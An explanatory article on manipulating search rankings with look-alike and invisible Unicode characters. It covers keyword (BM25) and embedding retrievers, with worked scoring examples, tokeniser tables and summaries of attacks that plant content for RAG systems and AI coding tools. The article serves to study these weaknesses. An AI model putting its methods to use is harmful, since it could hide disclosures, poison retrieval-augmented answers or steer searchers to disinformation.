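# Manipulating search rankings with look-alike and invisible Unicode characters

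## What are Unicode edits, and what can they do to a search result?

A Unicode edit changes the numbers a computer stores for a text but leaves the text looking the same, or nearly the same, on screen. Unicode is the standard that gives every letter, digit and symbol a number, and almost all web pages use it. Because search systems process these numbers rather than the shapes people read, someone who edits the numbers in a web page or a company filing can change its rank in search results without changing anything a reader would notice. The edit can push the document out of the results, bring it up for a specially prepared query or, in the most ambitious case, raise its rank for an ordinary query.

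### Code points, encodings and glyphs

Unicode assigns each character a number called its code point, usually written as U+ followed by a hexadecimal number. The Latin letter a, for example, is U+0061. An encoding determines how a file stores code points as bytes. UTF-8, the most common encoding, uses one to four bytes for each code point. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, breaks the process of displaying a file's text into steps. Software first turns the bytes into code points and looks up the characters. It then follows any control characters, which are instructions such as "run this text from right to left". Finally, it uses the chosen font to draw a shape, called a glyph, for each remaining character.

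Two different strings of code points can look the same on screen. Some of this duplication is deliberate. A file can store é as one code point, or as a plain e followed by a second code point that adds the accent, and Unicode treats the two as "canonically" equivalent. A looser relation, "compatibility" equivalence, covers cases such as the joined letters ﬁ and the separate letters f and i. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on errors in language corpora, describes both relations. Other duplicates arise because Unicode covers so many scripts. The version Boucher counted had 143,859 characters in 154 scripts. Most fonts draw the Cyrillic letter а (U+0430) exactly like the Latin a, but Unicode doesn't treat the two as equivalent in either sense, because they belong to different alphabets.

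### The four families of edit

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) sorted these edits into four families. Later work has kept these families, including *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which applies them to program code.

Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different code points. If someone swaps the Latin a in "paypal" for the Cyrillic one, the word looks the same. When Boucher used Google Translate to translate the altered word from English to Russian, the result was папа ("father") instead of the company's name. Such pairs are easy to find because the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, publishes one table of characters that fonts should draw identically and another of characters that people are likely to confuse.

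Invisible characters normally don't show up on screen. For example, the zero-width space, U+200B, is a formatting character that a writer can insert any number of times between any two letters. Boucher put 1,000 invisible characters into the title of a thesis chapter. Whether a character stays invisible depends on the software displaying it. In tests for *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), 130 of 235 control and format code points were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, but some of those may still show up in particular browsers or editors.

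Reordering relies on direction controls, which Unicode needs because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left and often appear on the same line as English. The right-to-left override, U+202E, makes the text after it display from right to left. If a file contains that control followed by 4321, the screen shows 1234. In one of Boucher's examples, a reader sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the French machine translation has account 4321.

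Deletion characters date from the era of teletypes and punched tape. If a file contains an X followed by a backspace (U+0008), software that obeys the backspace hides the X, but a program that reads the file directly still gets both characters. Deletion characters are the least practical family of edits for web search. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, found that they leave visible traces in most browsers. The edit also usually fails to survive copying and pasting, because most systems drop deleted text when a user copies it.

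### How search systems use the text

A retriever is the part of a search system that picks documents for a query. A lexical retriever scores each document by the words it shares with the query, usually with BM25, a formula based on word counts. *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) illustrates word counting with a two-word vocabulary, "hello" and "there", in which "hello there" becomes the vector [1, 1] and "hello hello" becomes [2, 0]. If someone inserted a zero-width space inside the "hello" of "hello there", a system that ignores words outside its vocabulary would store [0, 1], although readers would still see "hello". A system that indexes every string would instead store the edited word as a new and very rare word.

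A dense retriever can match a query to a document even when they share no words. A neural network turns the query and each document into vectors, called embeddings, and the retriever ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. Training places texts with related meanings near each other, so "dog" ends up closer to "cat" than to "hello". Spelling can still affect the ranking because the network works from the stored characters, not their appearance on screen. A tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. It may split an edited word into unusual fragments or replace it with a marker for "unknown", and either can shift the vector. *Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on protecting web pages from AI crawlers, reports that current language-model pipelines can still map invisible characters to tokens.

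Both kinds of retriever return a ranked list, and usually only the top of it matters. The top-k are the k highest-ranked documents, such as the ten links on the first page of results. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a retriever has fetched, and k may be only a handful. A person can turn to the second page of results, but a language model in a simple RAG system receives only the top-k, so a document ranked just below them can't affect its answer.

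### Hiding, surfacing and promotion

Writers on this subject often say that an attacker "manipulates rankings", which can mean any of three things. In the table below, d is the original document and d′ is its edited version. A clean query q is typed normally, and q′ is the same query with Unicode edits. S(q) stands for the top-k results for q.

| Aim | Query the user submits | What counts as success |
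|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Clean (q) | d′ is missing from S(q) |
| Surfacing | Edited (q′) | d′ appears in S(q′) |
| Promotion | Clean (q) | d′ ranks higher for q than d did |

The first two names come from *Boosting Big Brother*, where Boucher and colleagues score each test as 0 or 1 by the rule in the table, with the first page of results as S. For hiding to mean much, the unedited page must have been findable in the first place, so they ran unedited pages as a control. They add a broader measure, disruption, which is the share of the original results that vanish when the query contains edits:

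disruption = 1 − |S(q) ∩ S(q′)| / |S(q)|

If six of the ten original links remain, disruption is 0.4. This shows that the edits changed the results, but it doesn't measure whether the change helped the attacker's page.

Hiding is easiest for an attacker, who only has to break the match between the words people search for and the words in the index. Surfacing uses the same mismatch. If an unusual string of code points occurs only on the attacker's pages, those pages face almost no competition when somebody searches for exactly that string. Hiding and surfacing tend to occur together, since a page that uses only the edited form of a name will do badly in searches by people who type the name normally.

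Promotion, which means raising a document's rank, is the hardest of the three. The user's query contains none of the edits, so an edited word in the document cannot exactly match anything in it. In a lexical retriever, the direct effect of editing a query word in the document is to lose a match, and any gain has to come from elsewhere in the scoring. Promotion is more feasible against a dense retriever, because an edit moves the document's vector and could bring it nearer the query. The edit could just as well move it further away, so the attacker has to find edits that bring it closer.

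Promotion would also be the most useful to an attacker, because the victim need not copy anything or follow a prepared link. *Boosting Big Brother* describes an attacker who wants "highly ranked" pages, but he gets them by having the victim submit an edited query, which is surfacing rather than promotion. Even a perfect surfacing score is no evidence that the same page would rank higher for a clean query.

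### What the attacker controls and what he knows

An attacker who controls only documents can try to hide them from searches or promote them in the results. *Bad Characters* gives the example of a dishonest company that edits the bad news in its financial filings so that stock analysts' search engines miss it. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applies the idea to automatic fact-checking, where the attacker edits evidence relevant to a claim. The edits, often to names and main verbs, disrupted both the retrieval of the evidence and the model's assessment of it.

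An attacker who controls only the query can spoil a search, though this does not put a page of his own in the results. During the early research for *Bad Characters*, a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results. Boucher reports that the same phrase with 250 invisible characters added returned none until he and his co-authors told Google of the problem. A fact-checking system that searches the web has a similar weakness, because the claim it receives shapes the queries it sends. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) includes homoglyph edits to the claim among its simple baseline attacks.

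Surfacing requires the same edits in the search query and the web page, but an attacker can rarely control what someone else types. Boucher and colleagues describe a way around this. A disinformation campaigner builds websites that praise an unproven drug, with the same edit in every occurrence of its name. Once search engines have indexed the sites, she posts about the drug on social media, using the edited name there too. A reader who copies the long name into a search box gets a results page full of her websites. Anyone who retypes the name removes the edits and avoids this, but the campaigner needs only some readers to copy and paste.

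An attacker's options depend as much on his knowledge as on what he controls. In the drug example, he knows the query because he wrote it. To hide a page, a good guess at the likely search words may be enough, or he can edit every word on the page. To promote a document, it would help him to know the exact clean query and see the score the retriever gives the document, because he could then try edits and keep those that raise the score. If he doesn't know the query, he has to work with a guess, called a surrogate query, and hope that edits that help with it also help with what people type.

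Hiding a model's scores may hinder an attacker less than one would expect. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues attacked a model that sorts pairs of sentences into three classes. Using at most five edits, they forced the class they wanted up to 80.0% of the time when they could see the model's probabilities, and up to 79.6% when they could see only its answer. But a choice among three answers gives an attacker far more information than a ranking of millions of documents, where most edits may leave the visible order unchanged. An attacker with no access to the target can also develop edits on a different system. Edits that the same team prepared against Google's translation service also damaged Microsoft's translations, and vice versa.

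### Where the idea comes from

People used look-alike characters for fraud long before they used them against language models. Boucher's earliest example is from July 2000, when a site at "paypaI.com", with a capital I in place of the final l, tricked people into giving up their PayPal passwords. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024) traces homoglyph swaps in the security literature to a 2002 paper by Gabrilovich and Gontmakher. By 2018, attackers had used zero-width characters in extortion emails and in phishing links that got past Microsoft's filters.

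Machine-learning researchers began studying the subject around 2020. *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020) replaced every English e and a in machine-written text with Cyrillic look-alikes, and the share that a detector caught fell to 0.26%. In 2021, Pajola and Conti published the zero-width attack. They inserted invisible characters into the negative words in hateful tweets, either one in the middle of the word or one between every pair of letters. They tested the altered text on 12 commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, without any knowledge of the models behind them. The attack affected 11 of them, eight strongly. Google Translate turned "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you". *BadNL* (2020) also uses zero-width characters, as hidden triggers planted in a model's training data, so it is doubtful that Pajola and Conti were, as they believed, the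 first to study these characters in attacks on machine learning.

In their own controlled tests, they also found that a model that read text letter by letter and discarded characters it did not recognise was immune, because those included the characters used in the attack.

*Bad Characters* followed in June 2021 and tested all four families of edits on a wider set of language systems, including ones for translation, toxicity detection and name recognition. It used an evolutionary search to choose where to place the edits. One edit noticeably weakened the vulnerable models, and three broke most of them. Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, probably because the tokenisers ignored them or the training data already contained them. The paper discusses search engines only briefly, distinguishing attacks on searching, which put the edits in the query, from attacks on indexing,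 which put them in the document. Two years later, Boucher and Pajola together tested both kinds of attack on working search engines.

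## How does an edit change the score in keyword search?

Elasticsearch, one of the engines tested, is open source, and anyone can use its documentation to follow an edited word from the page to the final score. It runs on Lucene, a free software library for text search, and ranks documents with BM25 by default. Elasticsearch looks up a query's words in an index it built earlier instead of reading through every page, so the effect of a Unicode edit depends mostly on what went into that index.

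### From text to index

A tokeniser first cuts the text into words, called tokens. It keeps any string between two word boundaries, whereas the tokeniser in a dense retriever has a fixed vocabulary. The *Standard tokenizer* page of Elastic's Elasticsearch manual uses the example "The 2 QUICK Brown-Foxes jumped over the lazy dog's bone." The tokeniser cuts this into eleven tokens, splitting "Brown-Foxes" at the hyphen but keeping "dog's" whole.

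Filters then change or remove some of the tokens. The standard analyser in Apache Lucene converts them to lower case and removes stop words (very common words such as "the"), using a list that the operator can change. Many systems also reduce words to a root form, such as "books" to "book", which Pajola and Conti describe as stemming. Edits can interfere with both stop-word removal and stemming. If "the" contains a Cyrillic е, it no longer matches the stop list and stays in the index as an extra word. A stemmer may also fail to recognise a word ending that contains an edit.

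The remaining tokens go into an inverted index, which lists, for each distinct token, the documents that contain it and how often. The query goes through the same steps, and the system looks up each resulting token. Matching is exact, so an edited word gets its own entry.

This can cause trouble even without an attacker. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Normalize homoglyphs in mixed-script tokens when possible*, a thread on the bug tracker for Wikipedia and its sister projects, describes a case where somebody had typed the first O of the Russian word Озон ("ozone") as a Latin letter, and a search for either spelling did not find the other. The engineers then built a filter that also indexes a single-alphabet version of such words. When they tested it on 10,000 random articles per language, it added 1,064 tokens to a Russian sample of 2.9 million, but only 30 to an English sample of 3.2 million. Such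 mixed spellings are therefore very rare in ordinary English text, and BM25 gives rare words more weight.

### Where the tokeniser puts the word boundaries

A tokeniser may keep an edited word whole or split it, depending on the code point used in the edit. Elasticsearch's standard tokeniser and the Lucene tokeniser documented in *Class StandardTokenizer* both follow the word-break rules of Unicode Standard Annex #29. The table applies those rules to "postcard".

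| Edit | Effect under the default rules | Tokens in the index |
|---|---|---|
| None | No break between letters | postcard |
| Cyrillic а in place of Latin a | No break, because both are letters | One new word that looks like "postcard" |
| Zero-width joiner after "post" | No break, and the joiner stays in the word | One new word with an extra code point |
| Zero-width space after "post" | Break | post, card |
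| X and a backspace after "post" | Break at the backspace | postx, card |
| Letters reversed behind a right-to-left override | No break between letters | dractsop, possibly with a control character attached |

The two zero-width characters behave differently because the Unicode Consortium classifies them differently. Most formatting characters don't affect where a word ends, but the zero-width space is an explicit exception. It is meant to mark word boundaries in scripts such as Thai that don't put spaces between words.

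This makes the zero-width space a poor tool for surfacing, which needs a string that no other page contains. Splitting "postcard" produces "post" and "card", which many pages contain. If a zero-width space separates every letter, the index receives only single letters, which every page edited the same way also contains. That would explain why the zero-width space was the only edit that failed to surface pages in the Elasticsearch tests by Boucher and colleagues, although they inferred that Elasticsearch ignores the character in queries.

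### The BM25 formula

BM25 calculates a number for each query word and adds the numbers up:

score = sum over query words of IDF × f × (k1 + 1) / (f + k1 × (1 − b + b × L / A))

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length in tokens, and A is the average length in the collection. N is the number of documents, and n is the number that contain the word. Apache Lucene's *Class BM25Similarity* traces BM25 to a 1994 paper by Stephen Robertson and four colleagues. It gives this version of IDF and lists the default settings as k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75. Some software leaves out the factor (k1 + 1), which shrinks all scores in the same proportion and so doesn't change the ranking.

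Inverse document frequency (IDF) measures how rare a word is across documents. A word that occurs in few documents gets a higher IDF than one that occurs in most of them, because it better indicates what a document is about.

The rest of the formula deals with term frequency, the count f. More occurrences raise the score, but each adds less than the one before, and the multiplier always stays below k1 + 1, which is 2.2 with the default settings. The setting k1 controls how quickly the score levels off. At k1 = 0, only the presence of the word would count.

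The setting b controls length normalisation (unrelated to Unicode normalisation). Long documents tend to contain more of most words, so BM25 gives less weight to their word counts and more to those of short documents. This adjustment is strongest at b = 1 and absent at b = 0. For a document of average length, the bracket after k1 equals 1 for any b.

### A worked example

For example, a one-word query might match 1,000 documents in a collection of a million, including a page of average length that contains the word three times. The word's IDF is ln(1 + 999,000.5 / 1,000.5), or about 6.91. The frequency part is 3 × 2.2 / (3 + 1.2), or about 1.57. The page's score is the product of the two, 10.85.

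Now suppose somebody edits some of the three occurrences with a homoglyph or a joiner, so that each edited word stays in one piece and the length doesn't change.

| Query | Occurrences edited | Occurrences that match | IDF | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 3 | 6.91 | 10.85 |
| Clean | 1 | 2 | 6.91 | 9.50 |
| Clean | 2 | 1 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Clean | 3 | 0 | 6.91 | 0 |
| With the same edit | 3 | 3 | 13.41 | 21.07 |

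When an attacker tries to hide a page by editing a query word, editing the last occurrence lowers the score far more than editing the others. The first edit lowers it by only 1.36 points, but the third and last lowers it by 6.91. If the attacker misses one occurrence, perhaps in a caption, the page keeps 64% of its original score. Hiding a page from queries of several words is even harder, because the page keeps the points for any query word the attacker has not edited.

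The attacker's page scores 21.07 because no other page contains the edited string, so n falls from 1,000 to 1 and the IDF nearly doubles. The exact score hardly matters in a one-word search, where every other page scores 0, but it does matter when the user types ordinary words after the edited one. A clean page can score at most 15.2 points from one ordinary word as rare as the original, too few to overtake the attacker's page. With two such words, each occurring three times, it would score 21.7 and rank narrowly ahead, unless the attacker's page also contained those words.

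The advantage shrinks a little if the attacker publishes more pages with the same edited word. With 20 pages like this one, the IDF falls to 10.8 and each page scores about 17, still well above the 10.85 that the original page scored for the clean word.

### How could a score rise for a clean query?

Boucher and colleagues did not test promotion on Elasticsearch, so the gains below are calculated from the formula and the documented tokeniser rules, and no experiment has confirmed them.

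Hiding a query word from the index can raise a page's score only in systems that use an older form of IDF. As Bhayani explains in a blog post on BM25, the older formula lacks the added 1 inside the logarithm and turns negative for any word found in more than half the documents. Suppose a query word occurs in 600,000 of the million documents, and three times on the attacker's page. Under the older formula the word contributes −0.64, so the page would gain 0.64 points if edits hid the word from the index. Under Lucene's formula the word contributes +0.80, so editing it would only lower the page's score.

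An attacker could also try to reduce the number of tokens the software counts in the document. If the average length is 100 tokens and a page of that length shrinks to 80, the score in the worked example rises from 10.85 to 11.34. This gain of about 4.5% is enough to pass only a close competitor. Invisible characters can't easily achieve it, since they either leave the number of tokens unchanged or increase it. If heavy use of zero-width spaces increased the page to 500 tokens, its score would drop to about 5.8, even with all three query words intact.

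To lower the token count, the attacker needs a character that looks like a space but joins the words on either side. Annex #29 lists one, the narrow no-break space (U+202F), in the same class as the underscore. Under the default rules, replacing 20 ordinary spaces on a page with this character would remove 20 tokens. The joined words would no longer match searches for either word alone, so the attacker would have to leave the query words unjoined. Even joining nearly everything else on the page could not raise the score above 13.8. Readers may also notice the narrower gap. The method also depends on the tokeniser, because the Consortium lists this character among those that developers may reclassify for languages that write thousands with a space, as in 1 234, and it would then separate words again.

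Adding matches raises the score more. Suppose the query is "card" and a page of 100 tokens contains "card" twice and "postcard" once. Inserting a zero-width space after "post" gives the page a third "card" and raises its score from 9.50 to 10.83, after a tiny penalty for the additional token. If the page contained only "postcard", its score would rise from 0 to 6.88, and it would start to appear in the results. The edited page no longer matches "postcard". German would give an attacker many more places to do this than English, because it writes most compounds as one word.

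Visible punctuation can also split words. The Unicode Consortium leaves the hyphen out of its default definition of a word because people who search for "Hawkins" expect to find "Smith-Hawkins". A zero-width space splits a word in the same way, but invisibly. An attacker who could change the visible text could just add another "card", so the trick is useful only where the wording must stay the same, such as in a copy of an official document.

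Homoglyphs can also split a word if the tokeniser breaks wherever the alphabet changes. The default Unicode rules don't require these breaks, but Lucene's ICU tokeniser, an alternative with better support for several Asian languages, adds them. An operator could easily miss the difference, because Elastic's *ICU tokenizer* describes the tokeniser as behaving "much like" the standard one. *Namespace Lucene.Net.Analysis.Icu.Segmentation*, part of the manual for a .NET version of Lucene, does mention the breaks.

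Wikipedia's search engineers encountered these breaks as a bug. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Repair multi-script tokens split by the ICU tokenizer* gives the example of "chocolate" spelled with a Cyrillic о, which the tokeniser split into "choc", "о" and "late". A page with that spelling could then match a search for "late". The engineers had noticed the same risk with words that legitimately mix alphabets.

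They also found that a letter could affect words some distance away. Digits belong to no alphabet, so the tokeniser assigned them to whichever alphabet came before, even across a full stop. When "3a" came after the Russian word мир, the tokeniser split it into "3" and "a", and a search for "3a" no longer matched. A single Cyrillic letter could therefore break a match for a word that nobody had edited. The engineers have since written a filter that rejoins the pieces.

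## How does an edit move a document in embedding search?

A dense retriever turns a page into one vector, so a Unicode edit matters only if it changes that vector. This depends first on the tokeniser. Some tokenisers remove the edit before the text reaches the neural network, and others pass it on as extra tokens.

### One word in two tokenisers

Many dense retrievers descend from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and use its WordPiece tokeniser. BERT's published code first deletes every character that Unicode classes as a control or formatting character, except tabs and line breaks, which it turns into spaces. The tokeniser then splits the text at spaces and punctuation and looks up each word in a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. If a word is missing, it takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of the remainder,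 and so on. If it reaches a character that matches nothing, it replaces the entire word with a marker for "unknown".

If someone inserts a zero-width space into "bank", the cleaning step deletes it because it is a formatting character, and the network receives plain "bank". A Cyrillic а substituted for the Latin a survives the cleaning because it is an ordinary letter. BERT's English vocabulary has no entry for the altered word but does contain single Cyrillic letters, so the tokenizer splits the word into b, а and nk. A look-alike letter that the vocabulary lacks would do more damage, because the network would receive only the "unknown" marker in place of "bank", the same marker it would receive for any other word edited this way.

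A byte-level tokeniser works on the bytes of the stored text. Its vocabulary contains all 256 possible bytes, so it can encode any character, and it usually has no cleaning step that deletes invisible ones. In UTF-8 the Cyrillic а takes two bytes and the zero-width space takes three. The tokeniser joins byte sequences that were frequent in the text used to build its vocabulary, so the two bytes of a common Russian letter often become one token, while a rare invisible character may be split into one token per byte.

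| Edit to "bank" | WordPiece | Byte-level tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| None | bank | bank |
| Cyrillic а | b, а, nk | Pieces of the word around one or two tokens for а |
| Zero-width space after "ba" | bank (the edit vanishes) | Pieces of the word around one to three extra tokens |
| X and a backspace after "ba" | Pieces of "baxnk" | Pieces of the word, the X and the backspace |
| Letters reversed behind a right-to-left override | Pieces of "knab" | The override and pieces of "knab" |

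The invisible-character edit is the only one that WordPiece removes completely. In the last two rows, WordPiece deletes the control character but leaves the stray X or the reversed spelling.

Of the 130 invisible characters in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, 95 added four tokens each in the byte-level tokeniser of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and only two added a single token. Google's T5-small uses a different tokenisation method, which ignored six of the characters and turned each of the others into one extra token. That token was probably T5's "unknown" marker, in which case the network could detect a character there but not identify it.

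An attacker who uses invisible characters therefore has to consider the target model. Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli (2025), in *RAG-PULL*, hid such characters in queries and code to mislead AI coding tools that retrieve examples. They say the attack requires an embedding model whose tokeniser preserves the characters, and note that such models typically work at the byte level.

### From extra tokens to a different vector

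The network gives each token a vector and then adjusts it, layer by layer, according to the tokens around it. An edited word can therefore affect the vectors of unedited words nearby. Pooling then reduces all these vectors to one. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that BERT-style retrievers typically average the token vectors or use the vector of a special first token. Retrievers built on large language models typically use the last token's vector or an average.

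With averaging, the number of extra tokens directly affects the embedding. If one word on a page of 100 tokens goes from one token to three, its pieces make up only 3 of the 102 vectors in the average. But an attacker who puts an invisible character after every letter can add several times as many tokens as the page originally had. With last-token pooling, an edit early in the page can change the embedding only by changing the final token's vector.

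Extra tokens can also push text past the retriever's length limit. Li and colleagues cut documents off at 512 tokens for one older model and at 8,192 for the others. A 1,000-word page has roughly 4,500 letters, so inserting a three-token invisible character after each letter would add about 13,500 tokens. Even the 8,192-token limit would then exclude much of the page.

Most dense retrievers compare the finished vectors by cosine similarity:

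cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The dot product q · d multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths |q| and |d| makes the score depend only on the angle between the vectors. The score is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. *ProGRank* (2026), a paper on defending RAG systems, writes the same score as the dot product of two vectors already scaled to length 1.

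The score depends only on the angle between the query and document vectors, so an edit changes it by rotating the document's vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clean query has a similarity of 0.80 with a rival page and 0.55 with the attacker's target page, which correspond to angles of 36.9° and 56.6°. To match the rival's score, the target's vector has to turn by at least 19.8°, and a turn that small is enough only if it is directly towards the query. The same turn directly away from the query would lower the score to 0.24.

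A sideways turn of 19.8° would lower it slightly, to 0.52. This case matters most for an attacker who edits blindly, because current embeddings can have thousands of dimensions (4,096 for Alibaba's largest Qwen3 embedding model), and in such a space almost every random direction is nearly sideways. Real edits don't rotate vectors at random, but the geometry suggests why hiding a page is easier than promoting it. A page near the bottom of the top-k can drop out after a small loss, while a page far below the cutoff needs a large turn in one particular direction to get in.

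*Sticking to the Mean* (2025) describes "sticky tokens", which, when inserted repeatedly, pull the similarity between sentences towards the average similarity between the model's own token vectors, about 0.8 in one example. If an invisible character produced sticky tokens in such a model, an attacker could use it to raise a page's similarity to a query from 0.55 towards 0.8 without knowing the query. It would not help the page overtake rivals that already score above the average.

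### Editing the document versus editing the query

A dense retriever computes the vectors of its documents in advance and stores them. If an attacker edits the target page, only that page's vector changes, so all other pages keep their old scores. Editing the query changes its similarity to every document.

With all vectors scaled to length 1, call the target's vector t and the rival's r. The target ranks above the rival when q · t is greater than q · r. In the example the gap is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. An edit that turns t into t′ must close the whole gap by itself:

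q · (t′ − t) > 0.25

An edit that turns q into q′ needs only to reverse the order:

q′ · t > q′ · r

The scores in the table are again invented.

| Edit | Rival's score | Target's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.55 | Rival |
| Document, moderate shift | 0.80 | 0.65 | Rival |
| Document, large shift | 0.80 | 0.81 | Target |
| Query | 0.60 | 0.62 | Target |

In the last row, the target gains only 0.07 and comes first mainly because the rival's similarity falls. The target could lose similarity and still come first, as long as the rival lost more. But the scores of all other documents change too, and a query that drifts far from its original meaning may end up closest to pages on an unrelated topic.

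Promotion by definition involves a clean query, so the attacker must meet the harder condition. But an edited page keeps its new vector for every later search, while an edited query affects only one search.

Stambolic and colleagues gave their search program goals that differ in the same way. For an edited document, the program maximises similarity to the clean query. For an edited query, it maximises similarity to the target and minimises similarity to a reference snippet, usually the one closest to the original query. In one example, they added invisible characters equal to 10%, 25% and then 50% of the query's length. The query's vector moved steadily closer to the target's until the target was among its three nearest neighbours.

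An attacker who can edit both the query and the target doesn't need to search for effective edits. Stambolic and colleagues inserted the same invisible character at every other position in the query, and in the target code wherever it would still run. The shared character makes the two vectors artificially similar, and the paper reports retrieval success of up to 100%. This surfaces the target without the exact match that keyword search requires, because the two vectors only need to have a large enough component in common.

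Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EmoRAG*, found the same effect with visible emoticons. They planted five irrelevant texts containing an emoticon in each collection, including one with millions of entries, and added the same emoticon to the queries. Six retrievers returned the planted texts with F1 scores (which combine missed texts and false hits) of 0.96 to 1.00, compared with 0.00 for queries without the emoticon. An emoticon retrieved only texts with the same emoticon, and placing it only at the end was ineffective. The result is therefore evidence of surfacing but not of promotion. The researchers attribute the effect partly to the rarity of emoticons in training data. Many invisible characters are also rare there, but the study did not establish that they behave the same way.

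### What typing errors show

Researchers have measured how typing errors affect embeddings much more thoroughly than how Unicode edits do. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared random character changes with missing words in nine embedding models. Removing a word removes its tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, but changing one character makes the tokeniser re-split the whole word, often into unrelated pieces. At the same rate of corruption, character changes disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as missing words.

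The researchers then measured how well each model's similarity scores still agreed with human judgements. Agreement fell roughly as e^(−kε), where ε is the share of characters or words affected. Across the nine models, k ranged from 1.41 to 1.57 for missing words and from 5.68 to 8.70 for changed characters. On these curves, at ε = 10%, the models would keep about 86% of their original agreement when words are missing but only 42% to 57% when characters change. The comparison is somewhat unfair because changing 10% of characters damages about four in ten five-letter words. Still, k varied so widely for character changes that a test on one model is a poor guide to another.

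*TokSuite* (2025) points to the same mechanism. Tokenisers that store whole words as single tokens tended to be more vulnerable to a changed character than those that use smaller pieces. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) found that most word-level edits left a sentence's embedding close to the original, while many character-level edits moved it well away.

Li and colleagues compared how misspelled queries affect search results in two older-style retrievers, Contriever and BGE-M3, and six built on large language models. In each query, they misspelled one keyword of more than three letters by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping characters. They repeated the test with five random seeds on four collections and measured the relative drop in nDCG@10, which scores how high a system ranks relevant documents in the first ten results.

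On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with queries of about six words, Contriever lost about 42% of its score and BGE-M3 about 17%. Three general-purpose retrievers built on language models (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) lost 6% to 12%. Two others, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, which their developers had tuned for queries that need reasoning, lost about 27%, so building a retriever on a language model does not guarantee robustness. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models lost less on a collection of questions about Wikipedia, with the loss falling from 17.4% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 10.1% for the one with 8 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that training on large amounts of messy web text may explain the advantage, but they did not test this.

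They also found that retrievers whose document vectors lay close together suffered more from misspellings, with a correlation of 0.91 on MS MARCO. When vectors are close together, a small shift can move one past many neighbours. But training a small Qwen3 model to spread its vectors out did not make it more robust, so crowding may be a symptom of the weakness rather than its cause.

Li and colleagues ran a different test for documents. With full access to each model, they generated 50 documents of 50 tokens each, optimised to resemble groups of training queries, and checked whether any reached the top 20 for new queries. Across three collections, at least one did for 89% to 99.5% of queries against Contriever, 0.3% to 11% against Qwen3 and none against GTE. Contriever was easier to manipulate partly because it uses the plain dot product, so a document can score higher by having a longer vector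 as well as a better angle. Documents made for one model almost never worked on another, with success below 1% for every pair. The documents were visible gibberish, and the researchers could choose every token. Someone limited to Unicode edits has far less freedom, although they can start from a page that is already relevant.

### Why Unicode edits may behave differently

A typing error changes a much larger share of a six-word query than of a long page, so the drops that Li and colleagues measured are weak evidence of what one edited word does to a document. An attacker can make many edits, though. Readers would notice a page full of misspellings, but not hundreds of invisible characters inserted wherever the attacker chooses.

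Misspellings are also common in training data from the web, so a model can learn that "recieve" and "receive" mean the same thing. English words containing a Cyrillic letter are very rare, as the Wikipedia engineers' count showed, so a model has had few chances to learn what they mean. The tokeniser can also make a Unicode edit weaker or stronger than a typing error. WordPiece deletes a zero-width space, but it loses the whole word if the word contains a look-alike outside its vocabulary.

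Recent tests suggest that some chat models cope well with these characters. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports that many language models still performed notably well when invisible characters outnumbered visible ones several times over. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular chat models recognise many, but not all, homoglyphs and restore the original characters. Google's Gemini, for instance, failed to recognise one look-alike of the digit 7 that people can read easily.

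Retrievers built on such models may inherit some of this tolerance. However, a chat model can work out the meaning of a damaged text before it answers, while a retriever has to compress the text into one vector, which may retain traces of the edit even if the model has interpreted every word correctly. Using a larger retriever may not help. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the retrievers with at least 7 billion parameters were the most easily misled by a shared emoticon, though the smaller ones already scored 0.96 or more. This is consistent with the Qwen3 results, because a larger model may be better at repairing a damaged word but just as likely to treat a rare symbol in both texts as a sign that they belong together.

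Spelling changes can affect commercial embedding models. *SAGE* (2025) tested whether models place a document closest to a superficially altered copy, such as one with every tenth character missing, next closest to its summary, and farthest from a copy with a changed meaning. Google's gemini-embedding-001 scored between 0.298 and 0.333 on three collections, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scored 0.030 or less. Simple word overlap scored 0.128 to 0.185. These scores combine several kinds of change, so they don't isolate the effect of missing characters, which are also visible damage rather than Unicode edits.

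## How are effective edits found, and what does beam search add?

Nobody can tell from looking at a Unicode edit which way it will turn a document's vector, so an attacker has to try edits and measure the results. Published attacks treat this as a search problem. Each edit is a position in the text and a character to put there, and the attacker looks for the set of edits with the best score:

maximise s(q, d′), with at most B edits in d′

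Here s is the retriever's score for query q and edited document d′, and B is the attacker's edit budget. To hide a document, the attacker minimizes the score instead. Stambolic and colleagues see no need to limit invisible characters for stealth, but they still set a maximum because each additional edit lengthens the search.

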